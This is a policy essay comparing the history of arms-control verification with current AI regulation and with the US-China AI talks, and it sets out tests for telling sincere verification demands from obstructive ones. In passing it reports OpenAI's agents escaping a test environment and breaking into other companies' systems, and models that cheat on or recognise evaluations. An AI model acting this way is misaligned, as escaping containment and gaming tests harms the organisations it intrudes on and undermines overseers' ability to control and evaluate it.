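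With the best available correction, a few Soviet tests seemed to exceed the limit, but all were within the scatter that van der Vink and Paine would expect if the Soviet Union had complied. The treaty addressed the remaining doubt by requiring each country, on ratification, to give the other the actual yields of two tests at each distinct test area, so that analysts could check their formula. Senators hesitated to ratify because they were not confident in the measurements, and while the treaty remained unratified, the data that would have improved the measurements stayed secret. The two governments did not exchange the data until 1988.

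Van der Vink and Paine conclude that opponents of a full test ban misrepresented the uncertainty to protect weapons testing. They plainly sympathize with such a ban, but their evidence goes beyond the technical dispute. The Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations openly opposed further test limits. When Bush finally submitted the treaty with much stricter verification, his administration gave a new reason to wait, saying that a trial period of unspecified length must come before any new restriction.

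Supporters of a ban also had reason to delay the treaty. Jimmy Carter withdrew it from the Senate because he wanted a complete ban and feared that senators would attach conditions to the weaker agreement. The long delay is therefore not, by itself, evidence that opponents of arms control obstructed the treaty.

### Demands made in the expectation of refusal

In the SALT I talks, the United States and the Soviet Union could have banned missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. Satellites could count launchers but could not see how many warheads a missile held, so there was a technical reason for on-site inspection. But Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that Nixon "had directed us to raise the flag of on-site inspection" if Moscow proposed a ban. Smith added that Nixon must have known the Soviet Union would almost certainly refuse.

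Smith received the instruction himself but inferred the motive, so his account is strong evidence of the instruction and weaker evidence of the motive. SALT I did not limit missiles with multiple warheads. SALT II later did, including a ceiling of 1,200 on their launchers. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the parties were to rely entirely on satellites and other national monitoring. SALT II therefore shows that Washington could accept some limits on these weapons without inspection. It doesn't prove that inspection had been unnecessary for a ban, which is harder to monitor than a ceiling because even a few hidden missiles would matter.

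The Reagan administration argued that nobody could verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons. SIPRI quotes an analysis which found that many of the officials using this argument opposed "the very concept" of such a ban, while other analysts made a strong case that monitors could verify one. This does not prove that the argument was a pretext, since an official may dislike an agreement and also sincerely believe that the other side could cheat on it. But better monitoring probably would not have won over the officials the analysis described.

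Soviet negotiators could use verification in the same way. During SALT II, they argued that satellites could not tell a nuclear cruise missile from a conventional one, which was true and militarily important. They reportedly offered to limit the encryption of missile test data, a major American concern, in return for a total ban on cruise missiles. Krass thinks their worry was probably genuine, although the proposal would also have stopped an American weapon.

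In the count of proposals in Krass's chapter, nearly all American plans and two-thirds of Soviet ones included intrusive monitoring, and these proportions hardly changed between 1960 and 1980. The count does not distinguish serious proposals from those made for the other side to reject, a practice one historian called "onus-shifting".

### When the other side agreed

Some governments had to decide how to respond when a rival accepted much of what they had asked for. In March 1955, the United States and its allies proposed large arms cuts in stages, none of which would begin until an international control body reported that it could enforce that stage. In May, the Soviet Union unexpectedly agreed to inspectors at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields during the first stage of disarmament.

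The American delegate welcomed the change but said the plan still fell short of minimum safety requirements. The United States then broke off the talks, which never resumed, and later withdrew its earlier positions. Eisenhower proposed Open Skies instead. Krass regards this as a missed opportunity. The American reservations may have been sound, but the obvious way to find out whether the Soviet Union would address them was to keep negotiating.

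Moscow's acceptance of intrusive inspection in the INF talks led American officials to drop their demand for unrestricted inspections in 1987, because Soviet inspectors would have gained the same right in the United States. The final treaty let inspectors visit the missile bases and support facilities that each side had listed, and the places where the missiles were destroyed.

The retreat could mean that the original demand had been a bluff, or that American officials had wanted broad access to Soviet sites without ever seriously considering the consequences of granting the same access in return. Either way, they signed a treaty with far less access than they had described as necessary, and it eliminated the missiles it covered. Mayhew and colleagues attribute the treaty's collapse in 2019 to mutual accusations of violations that the parties could not resolve.

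An extravagant verification demand can still lead to a useful agreement. In 1984, Vice-President George Bush presented a draft ban on chemical weapons that would have required states to open all military and government-owned or controlled facilities to inspection at short notice. The Soviet state owned nearly all of the country's industry, while private companies owned most American chemical plants, so the draft would have exposed far more of the Soviet economy. The Soviet government promptly condemned the plan as intelligence-gathering. Yet a Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997, and its inspectors can make routine visits, as well as challenge inspections when one state accuses another.

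### A convention without inspectors

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the strongest case for being suspicious of other parties to a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned these weapons but created no inspectorate, and states agreed only to consult one another about suspected breaches. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme.

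The United States accepted the Biological Weapons Convention knowing that it was hard to verify. In 1976, its arms control agency explained that biological weapons were of doubtful military use and would not significantly affect the balance between nuclear powers, so an undetected violation would matter little. This reasoning clearly applied the standard of adequate verification, but the Soviet Union evidently valued the weapons more than the agency had assumed. A government deciding which violations are too small to matter therefore has to consider how useful they look to the other side.

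A Soviet commentary quoted by Krass said that limited checks were enough because such weapons could "be controlled without particular difficulty". But while the Soviet government was content with weak checks, its programme was breaking the agreement. In the test ban talks, by contrast, Soviet opposition to inspection seems to have come largely from fear of exposing weakness.

Inspections might not have caught the programme, because a guilty laboratory could have explained everything in it as civilian work. But they would at least have forced the government to maintain a cover story in front of specialists and to involve more people in the deception.

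States later negotiated a protocol to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States, which had often pressed Moscow to accept inspections, rejected it in 2001. Wasil and colleagues attribute the American objection to fears that inspections would reveal proprietary information. That concern had a basis, since the country has a large biotechnology industry. Daley also lists disputes over defensive biological research and export controls. The rejection left the convention without verification, the lack of which had already helped the Soviet Union cheat.

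### Scores for 31 agreements

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification provisions of 31 agreements from 0 to 100 to find out whether states design stronger checks for more dangerous weapons. The work comes from a two-day research event that the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University held in April 2026.

The score combines the number of verification mechanisms, the depth of inspectors' access, whether inspectors are independent, and whether a state can refuse or delay a visit. It also counts provisions for satellites and other national monitoring, and how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover. Wan and colleagues gave the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access.

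Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones, but there were large exceptions. START I scored highest, at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.82, while the Open Skies treaty, which covers observation flights, scored 36.47. Wan and colleagues conclude that political conditions explain these exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. They attribute the high scores to political symmetry, since the United States and the Soviet Union had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks from each other.

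The biological case fits Wan and colleagues' conclusion, but their scores do not establish it, because they measured the treaties' provisions and did not measure political conditions in a comparable way. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran ranked fourth, with a score of 48.82, and it was far from symmetrical. Iran accepted limits and inspections in return for sanctions relief, and the six powers on the other side did not open their own nuclear programmes in exchange.

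The rankings also depend on the chosen weights. Suppose one treaty scores 80 for depth of access and 20 for independence of inspectors, and another scores the reverse. With equal weights, they tie at 50. If depth counts double, the first gets 60 and the second 40. Wan and colleagues let users of their online tool change the weights, so users can see how sensitive a ranking is to them, but not which weights are right.

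The database contains only agreements that states reached, so it leaves out the talks that failed, including those in which a demand for strict verification may have prevented a treaty. This makes obstruction harder to study. A high score also does not guarantee that checks will last. Russia stopped allowing inspections under New START, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting requirements and checks triggered by particular events would be more feasible for advanced AI models than deep access to systems and training data. This is a reasonable judgement about what states might accept, but the Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of relying on reports alone.

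### From weapons tests to training runs

The historical cases cannot be used to estimate how likely it is that a demand for strict AI verification is sincere. Historians have studied these disputes because they were controversial. American archives and memoirs are also much more open than Soviet ones, so tactical demands by Washington are easier to find than tactical refusals by Moscow. Evidence of motive also tends to appear late. The Soviet negotiators who had to respond to Nixon's instruction, for example, did not have Smith's account of it.

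The technologies also differ. Unlike a nuclear test, a training run sends out no seismic waves. Private companies own much of the relevant AI equipment, so a government would have to expose their secrets as well as its own. Daley adds that some nuclear agreements rested on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it. Governments that expect a permanent lead in AI may not see a similar stalemate.

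Some problems in designing an arms control agreement also apply to AI. The partial test ban covered the tests that governments could monitor, and underground testing became routine. If an AI agreement limited only large training runs, developers might put more effort into improving finished models or into methods that need less computation. Governments could still find the limit worthwhile, as they did with the end of American and Soviet atmospheric tests and their fallout, but it would be unlikely to stop the competition.

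Negotiators of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty postponed the exchange of test data until ratification, although the data would have helped settle whether ratification was safe. Governments negotiating over AI could avoid this problem by exchanging calibration data from a few agreed training runs before they accept any limit, so that inspectors can learn how accurately their instruments measure a run of known size.

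## Where AI rules and talks have waited for better verification

The clearest cases of AI rules waiting for better checks come from domestic law, because no government has yet bargained over the size of AI training runs as Kennedy and Khrushchev bargained over inspections. European companies said that nobody had written down how to comply with the rules, and American critics said that there was no known way to test for the dangers. Their demands were milder than those made in the test ban talks, since neither group publicly asked for proof that no breach existed.

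### Europe's late standards

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Developers of these systems must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act doesn't say what level is appropriate for a recruitment tool. European technical standards are meant to supply such details, and a company that follows an approved standard is presumed to meet the corresponding duty.

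In May 2023, the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver these standards by the end of April 2025. They missed the deadline because experts from many countries had to agree on subjects where engineers had little settled practice. In October 2025, they adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work and aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. That would be about 20 months late and after 2 August 2026, when the duties for most high-risk systems were due to begin.

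In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, had already called on the Commission to "stop the clock" on the rules for two years. Shortly before, the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had complained that the rules would take effect without common standards. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed one in a package of legal changes called the Digital Omnibus. It cited the late standards and member states that had been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the Act.

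The Commission at first wanted the duties to begin six months after it confirmed that adequate standards or guidance existed, or twelve months after for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. If that confirmation never came, the duties would begin anyway on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The final law, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, made those two dates the fixed start dates. This delayed the duties by 16 months for most high-risk systems and by 12 months for AI in regulated products.

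The standards were late, but postponement was not the only remedy. Companies can comply without a standard, though at greater expense and legal risk. The Act also lets the Commission write substitute rules, called common specifications, when standards fail to arrive. Some supporters of a pause also had concerns that finished standards would not have resolved. In their letter, the companies complained of complex and overlapping regulation. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, called in September 2025 for a pause in the high-risk rules until Europe better understood their drawbacks.

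The difficulty of getting many experts to agree on a new subject is enough to explain the delay in writing the standards. Companies supply many of those experts, so a suspicious observer could accuse them of benefiting from their own slowness, but this is only an inference.

Critics of the Omnibus replied that people would go without protection for longer. The EU's data protection authorities raised similar concerns in a joint opinion in January 2026. The lack of protection could last beyond the 16-month delay, because the Act generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years.

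### California's veto and the laws that followed

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered AI models that took more than $100 million and more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, test whether the models could cause mass casualties or comparable harm, and take reasonable care to prevent such harm. From January 2026, they would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year.

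Eight Democratic members of Congress from California urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto SB 1047. They argued, among other things, that methods for testing AI models were in their infancy and that the federal standards developers were supposed to draw on did not yet exist. This description of the science was reasonable, but it would have been a stronger objection to a law that set a passing score. SB 1047 prescribed no particular test and left developers to choose and justify their own. The objection still had some force, because a court would eventually have had to decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, with no accepted method to use as a comparison.

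The members of Congress also feared that the bill would harm California's technology industry and developers who release their models' weights to the public. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, mainly for a different reason. He thought that a rule based on a model's size and cost could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Better tests would have helped to show whether he was right, but his complaint was that the bill regulated the wrong models. Several large AI companies had lobbied against the bill and stood to save money from the veto. This gave them an interest in delay, but it doesn't show that their technical arguments were insincere.

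Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53. In the meantime, a group of experts he had appointed had recommended disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. The new law requires large developers to publish their safety procedures, say how they assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. Like SB 1047, it lets developers choose their tests, but it drops that bill's annual audits. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar approach.

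The Decoder reports that Anthropic supported both of these laws, as well as SB 315 in Illinois, before Amodei concluded in June 2026 that transparency was no longer enough. He cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had disrupted cybersecurity. He wants AI regulation to follow the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft designs before they enter service. The comparison slightly overstates the maturity of AI testing, since aviation inspectors can draw on decades of crash investigations and well-understood physics, while AI evaluators still disagree about how to score a model that cheats.

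Some states have begun to require or prepare for outside checks without waiting for that disagreement to end. California has decided to set up a registry of AI auditors, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. A registry can help developers find qualified auditors, though it cannot settle what those auditors should test. A fixed start date also gives auditors a reason to develop methods that companies would otherwise have little reason to buy.

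The federal government had already restricted models on much less settled evidence, without waiting for a standard test. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers because officials judged that it had similar capabilities. These cases don't show whether officials judged the models correctly, and developers could fairly complain that they had no published criterion to meet.

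### A letter asking for the missing tools

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at first, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The Institute for Progress later put the number at over 1,300. The letter says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across all the leading developers, and asks the US government to support an international effort to build them.

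A government could use this sentence as a reason to wait, but the signatories did not ask anyone to postpone a rule until the tools were ready, or ask for a slowdown now. The blogger thezvi, who strongly endorses the request, reads it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* as a call to prepare for coordination later. The letter leaves open how good the tools would have to be. Choussat and Khoja think that inspectors could verify a slowdown with existing methods, so they would presumably say that the missing tools are political.

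The companies' incentives may be as large an obstacle as the state of the technology. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither competed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. He spoke after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into other companies' systems, which led OpenAI to pause its training.

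How much verification would help depends on whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a company values a joint slowdown at 3 units and a race at 1, and gets nothing if it slows down alone. If racing while the others slow down is worth 5 units, the company will race even when it is certain that the others have slowed down. Perfect monitoring would deter it only if a breach also carried a penalty of more than 2 units.

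If racing alone is worth only 2 units, perhaps because the company fears an accident, the company prefers to slow down if it thinks the others probably will. If the probability that they do is *p*, slowing down is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Slowing down is better once *p* exceeds 50 per cent, so fairly modest checks might be enough. But if the company expected to lose 20 units by slowing down alone, it would need to be about 95 per cent sure of the others. Anthropic's statement that it would expect to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did so suggests that it prefers slowing down together to racing alone. Anthropic does not say in the statement how sure it would need to be.

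### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed a check that companies could begin without waiting for new technology. Each would embed an independent evaluator with access like an employee's. This was the first of three steps, followed by industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress and then cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it.

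An evaluator inside a company could make up for some weaknesses of current tests. Someone who can read training records and talk to staff may notice that a model has learned to recognise tests, or that the company stopped looking for a dangerous ability too early. This resembles whole-lab inspection, but without inspectors from a rival state.

Its value depends on terms that the companies' pledges do not guarantee. An evaluator gives outsiders little assurance if the company can dismiss it or suppress its conclusions, and METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed that a developer may hold a legal right to block some findings. Evaluators in American companies also cannot see what Chinese companies are doing. This matters to Amodei, who wrote in the same essay that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the US and the world" (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore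 alert system for AI safety*).

### Washington and Beijing

AI talks between the United States and China have moved slowly, although neither government has publicly made them conditional on near-complete verification. In 2024, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* reports that little cooperation followed until 2026 and links this to China's determination to narrow the American lead in AI.

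The two governments have also differed over what such talks are for. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that in an earlier round, China seemed to treat the dialogue as one way to stabilise the whole relationship, much like past climate talks. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated it as a matter of national security and technology governance. Governments that disagree about the purpose of a meeting can make little progress even if neither distrusts the other's evidence.

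After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the two leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Lim and Kok report that the idea was discussed during the visit but did not become formal. Four months later, on 20 September, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, announced that the dialogue existed. The rivalry between the two countries had worsened in the meantime. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy the abilities of American models. Beijing called the accusation groundless.

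When the first round of the dialogue took place, Roytburg (2026) noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly rejecting limits on AI. According to The Straits Times, his stated reason was to preserve American leadership, a concern that better verification would not have addressed.

Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month but reached no formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). A White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. The dialogue's next exchange was to take place by November.

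The incident channel needs less verification than a limit on AI development would. If China reports only half of its serious incidents, the United States still learns about that half and is no worse off for receiving the reports. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, quoted by Lim and Kok, argues that the two sides don't need to trust each other first, because the channel is based on vulnerabilities they share. The danger is that a government might take a lack of reports to mean that nothing has happened.

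Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and would probably need technical staff. He expects the channel's durability to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. California's reporting law provides a small part of such a system, but its reports go to the state rather than the federal government.

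Past channels also give some reason for doubt. In 1999, after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that a notification system was easily achievable but questioned whether the two governments would use it effectively. He also noted that the plan left out private companies, which are likely to learn of most incidents first.

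### What came of the November round

On 16 November, six days after Bessent outlined an exchange of testing methods, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

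Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The next day Bessent announced the pledge that humans would always take part in military decisions made by AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He added that the pledge would not affect competition between the two countries, and that he wanted American companies to keep their lead.

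The pledge did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. By contrast, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders issued a written declaration in Shenzhen that repeated an older statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

The AI pledge may need clearer terms before it needs a way to verify it. Bessent did not define a major military action, or say whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds counts as a human taking part. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine. Inspectors could not judge compliance until the two governments had settled such questions.

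Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. He had refused to add guardrails two months earlier. No new verification method had appeared to explain the change, but the political situation had shifted. KJZZ mentions a series of technology outages in the United States, after which Trump replaced the White House cyber director, and opposition from voters in both parties to the unrestricted growth of data centres.

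Trump still saw AI as a race. "Whoever wins SI wins," he said at the same press conference, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted there, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. On that reading, the talks can fairly easily produce channels and exchanges of information, but agreeing to limit development would be much harder, even with good monitoring. The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

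### Better checks or only more time

Europe's delay has the best chance of producing better checks, because people are working on the missing standards and have a deadline. If CEN and CENELEC finish at the end of 2026, companies will have about 11 months to apply the standards before the first duties begin. If the work slips by another 20 months, to August 2028, it will end about nine months after those duties begin. The EU would then have to enforce the duties without finished standards, as it could have done in 2026, or postpone them again.

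The gain from waiting in the United States is less clear. Audits under SB 1047 would have started in January 2026, and audits in Illinois will start two years later. The tests have not become settled since Newsom's veto. In 2026, METR gave three very different estimates for one model, and OpenAI withdrew its support for two programming benchmarks. Legislators made progress by choosing duties that depended less on a particular test, and they could have done this in 2024. An earlier start would have given the public two more years of audit reports, though some of the first auditors might have used poor methods.

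Waiting does not bring a verification method closer if nobody is building it. In the two years after the United States and China made their 2024 nuclear pledge, ideas for verification improved, but most of the better ones came from independent researchers. The two governments did not use the time to test equipment together or exchange calibration data. Bessent's planned exchange of testing methods could be a first step towards such work.

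## How to tell a substantive demand from an obstructive one

When a government or company asks for better checks before it accepts an AI rule, the other parties have to decide whether to meet the request, bargain over it or go ahead anyway. A substantive demand addresses a real risk, and the other side could in principle meet it. An obstructive demand serves to prevent or postpone agreement. Krass wrote for SIPRI that a "shifting and indistinct line" separates real concerns about verification from spurious ones, and he left it to analysts and citizens to find that line.

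Motives usually stay hidden until archives open, so observers have to judge them by what people ask for and how they behave. Six questions can help. Daley and Krass raise some of them, and the others are inferences from the history of arms control. Nobody has tested the combined set on past negotiations, so the answers are clues and do not add up to a score.

### What the demand requires

A negotiator should be able to say which breach inspectors must detect, with what probability and how quickly. Daley expects disputes over a compute threshold to centre on these points. If a government asks for a 90 per cent chance of detecting an undeclared run of 10²⁶ operations within 60 days, engineers know what to build and the other side knows what it would be accepting. A government that asks for full confidence that nobody is cheating can call any system inadequate.

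In the extreme case, no evidence would satisfy the person demanding it. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, believed that a communist government was essentially evil, and he feared that agreements with Moscow would lead Americans to lower their guard. SIPRI cites a study of his public statements that found no correlation between Soviet behaviour and his attitude, so Soviet officials who wanted better relations could apparently have done nothing to convince him.

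A vague demand may still be sincere. Early in a negotiation, nobody may know what detection rate is achievable. A government may also keep the detection rate it requires secret so that a party planning to cheat cannot work out how much would go undetected. An obstructive negotiator can also demand a precise rate, choosing one that no one can achieve.

The required detection rate should also be in proportion to the harm a missed breach would do, which is the standard of Krass's substantive school. If detection takes away a cheat's gain, someone who insists on a 99 per cent chance of detection implies that the breach is worth 99 times as much to the cheat as the penalty for getting caught. Others can fairly ask for the reasoning behind that figure. That requirement would be hard to defend for a training run that rivals could match within three months, and easier for one that might give a state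 a permanent lead.

Honest people disagree widely about the value of a lead in AI, so a demand that looks excessive to one may look modest to another. Inconsistency is better evidence of obstruction than how excessive a demand looks. An official who calls a small lead decisive when discussing inspections but unimportant when discussing his own country's secret projects is probably choosing the estimate to suit the argument.

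### How the people making it behave

Some negotiators ask for more as soon as the other side has met their demand. This is suspicious, because someone who wanted the original assurance should be closer to signing once they have it. But they may have a good reason to raise the standard. The American government had a good reason after the 1958 conference of experts, when, as Corden notes, new investigations made underground tests look harder to monitor.

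In AI, sincere negotiators will often have reason to raise a standard after the other side meets it, because the technology changes. Suppose that obstructive negotiators do this 90 per cent of the time and sincere ones 30 per cent of the time. An observer who initially thought obstruction and sincerity equally likely should be 75 per cent sure of obstruction after seeing the standard rise. If the technology changes so quickly that sincere negotiators raise their standards 60 per cent of the time, the observer should be only 60 per cent sure.

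People can also keep distrusting someone who behaves well. In an experiment that Krass describes, students supervised two workers, only one of whom they could watch closely. Both workers produced the same amount, but when the supervisors had to choose which one to watch more closely, almost all showed that they trusted the unwatched worker more, presumably because the other might have been working only under observation. An inspector who finds nothing wrong at a declared data centre may likewise conclude that the operator is complying only because of the inspections, and sincerely ask for more of them.

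One test is whether the people making the demand would accept the same inspection themselves. SIPRI questioned whether the United States would, and the American retreat in the INF talks later confirmed that doubt. An American official who wants China to hand over its data centre logs should be able to say whether Chinese inspectors could read the logs of a centre that serves American intelligence agencies.

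An official who refuses to grant the access they demand from the other side may not have thought about the consequences of the demand, so a refusal does not prove bad faith. Nor do the two sides always need identical access, because a country whose press and courts expose its own breaches can reasonably ask for more than it gives. An offer to open everything can also mislead, because a government can safely make it if it expects its rival to refuse.

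Observers can also check whether the people making the demand support the research that would meet it. This test is an inference from cases such as the neglected experiments on muffled nuclear explosions. Someone who says that an agreement must wait for a better device should want engineers to build it. However, a sincere critic may decline to fund research that seems hopeless, and an obstructive one may fund a lot of research because it takes a long time.

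Finally, people should judge the absence of an agreement as strictly as the agreement itself. This extends Harold Brown's reply that adequacy depends on the alternative. Suppose inspectors would have a 60 per cent chance of finding a hidden training run, and intelligence agencies alone would have 20 per cent. A critic who calls 60 per cent unacceptable should explain why 20 per cent is tolerable. The critic may have a good answer, such as that without an agreement their own country gives nothing up and remains on its guard. But a critic who never mentions the 20 per cent is comparing the agreement only with perfect verification.

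The answers to these questions often share a cause. A person who believes a small lead in AI would be decisive will probably ask for a very high detection rate, keep worrying after the other side has met it, and prefer an open race that their country expects to win. Three suspicious answers from that person may reflect one sincere belief, so they should not count as three separate pieces of evidence.

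### Lessons from tobacco and climate policy

Historians have studied deliberate demands for more proof most closely in disputes over public health and the environment. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how, from the 1950s, American tobacco companies responded to evidence that smoking causes cancer by paying for research and publicity that stressed unsettled scientific questions. The epidemiologist David Michaels took the title of *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008) from a 1969 tobacco company memorandum containing the phrase "doubt is our product". He shows how other industries hired consultants to reanalyse studies until the link between a chemical and a disease looked uncertain.

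Tobacco companies only had to persuade people that the evidence against smoking was too weak to act on, not prove that smoking was safe. They could keep doing so for decades because science never removes all doubt. Oreskes and Conway found that a few of the same physicists later questioned the evidence on acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They attribute this largely to the physicists' hostility to government regulation, so money is not the only motive to look for.

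*Merchants of Doubt* also describes how Team B, a panel of outside critics, reviewed the CIA's estimates of Soviet strength in 1976. The panel had no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed a new way of detecting submarines, but it reasoned like Krass's metaphysical school and suggested that a working system might already exist undetected.

Tobacco companies supported a lot of research, so supporting research is a weak sign of good faith. Their history also suggests asking who paid for a study and whether the sponsor could block its publication. But the comparison fails in part because independent scientists largely agreed by the 1960s that smoking caused lung cancer, while researchers on AI verification largely agree that many of their methods are immature. A person who doubts those methods is often repeating what specialists say.

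Arms control also differs from epidemiology because a state, unlike a tumour, may try to evade better detection, for example by moving its chips to a building that inspectors do not know about. Worst-case thinking therefore makes more sense in arms control. Historians could show what the tobacco companies intended because lawsuits forced the release of millions of internal documents, but nobody has comparable evidence about today's AI negotiators.

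The comparison with tobacco companies fits domestic AI rules better than treaties. A developer that sells a model while asking others to prove it dangerous is in a roughly similar position, although independent researchers have documented faults in AI evaluations. A state that demands inspections under a mutual agreement would have to undergo them itself.

Supporters of an agreement can also manufacture confidence, so their funding and methods should get the same scrutiny as those of sceptics. According to accounts that SIPRI cites, Henry Kissinger pressed intelligence analysts during SALT I for figures that would help him negotiate. A former member of his staff recalled having to make sure that a Soviet proposal fell in the middle of the projected range, and said that the numbers attributed to the Soviets had come from Kissinger.

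### Tamper-proof chips before any limit on training

Suppose a government says it will accept no limit on AI training until every advanced chip carries a monitoring device that nobody can tamper with. The concern is sound, since attackers have broken security hardware that experts had certified. But the government has not said how large a training run the devices must detect, how quickly they must detect it, or how much money and skill they must assume an attacker has. No engineer can show that a device will resist every future attack, so the government could always say that its condition had not been met.

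The demand is also the same for every possible limit, although a generous limit could work with weaker protection than a near-total ban. And if the government rejects counting chips and installing cameras in the meantime, it chooses to know less about its rival's chips than it could.

A version of the demand that the other side could meet might limit training runs to 10²⁶ operations and take effect in two stages. Inspectors would first count chips at declared data centres and restrict the connections between them. In the second stage, the parties would rely on monitoring devices, but only after a joint trial in which an attack team had a year and $50 million to defeat them. The devices would have to show at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting a forbidden run within 30 days.

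The parties would also agree beforehand on what counts as passing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the detection rate is at least 90 per cent, the devices would have to catch all of 29 independent test runs. Allowing one miss would require 46 runs. Without this agreement, the parties could dispute whether a trial with one miss in 29 was a pass, with supporters citing the detection rate of almost 97 per cent and opponents citing the miss.

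The parties would also need a limit on false alarms and a separate requirement for undeclared chips, with its own detection rate. All these figures are invented, and a sincere government might want different ones. A government that answers the rewritten demand with its own figures is negotiating. If it instead drops the subject of tampering and raises an unrelated objection, it probably had another reason to refuse.

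### Validated tests before any duty to evaluate

Suppose a developer tells legislators that it will support a duty to evaluate AI models only after scientists have fully validated the tests. It reasonably fears that a faulty test could keep a safe model off the market. But it demands full validation whether the duty is to run a test, publish the result or withhold a model that fails, even though running an imperfect test and reporting the result would burden it fairly little.

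"Fully validated" also has no fixed meaning. If the developer can cite each new generation of models as a reason to restart validation, the duty may never begin.

Legislators could ask whether the developer already relies on the same tests. If it publishes the scores to reassure customers, it should explain why they are too unreliable to report to a regulator. It might answer that a regulator, unlike a customer, could punish it for a bad score. That would be a good reason to object to penalties but not to reporting. Legislators could also ask whether the company lets outside researchers test its models without safeguards, which they need to do to validate the tests.

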